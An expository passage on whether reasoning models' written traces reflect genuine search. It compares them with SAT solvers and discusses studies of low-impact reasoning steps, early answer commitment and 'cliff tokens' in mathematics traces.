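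A small effect from deleting steps is also weaker evidence against search than it may appear. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. A real search produces many such steps. On the satisfiable formula from the matched pair, a solver might set a to false, meet the conflict over d, and then find the witness with a, b and c true. Once it has the witness, deleting the failed branch doesn't change the answer, but refuting the unsatisfiable formula requires both branches.

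When a model settles on its answer is informative for the same reason. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step of a trace. Reasoning models typically moved suddenly from changing guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at this point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

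A solver could show the same pattern on a satisfiable formula, because it is finished once it finds a satisfying assignment, and any further steps only check that assignment. It can conclude that a formula is unsatisfiable only after ruling out every branch. If a language model were already almost certain to answer "unsatisfiable" with half the branches unexplored, it would be relying on something other than a completed refutation, even if it later wrote out a valid one.

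The step that changes a model's chance of reaching the right answer may not be the one that contains the error. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies single tokens after which that chance drops sharply. When a mathematics trace was failing, removing the first such token and letting the model continue could lead to the right answer. In one example, a Qwen3-4B trace contained two of these tokens and a calculation error elsewhere, and the model still reached the right answer. A checker would have marked the calculation as the fault.
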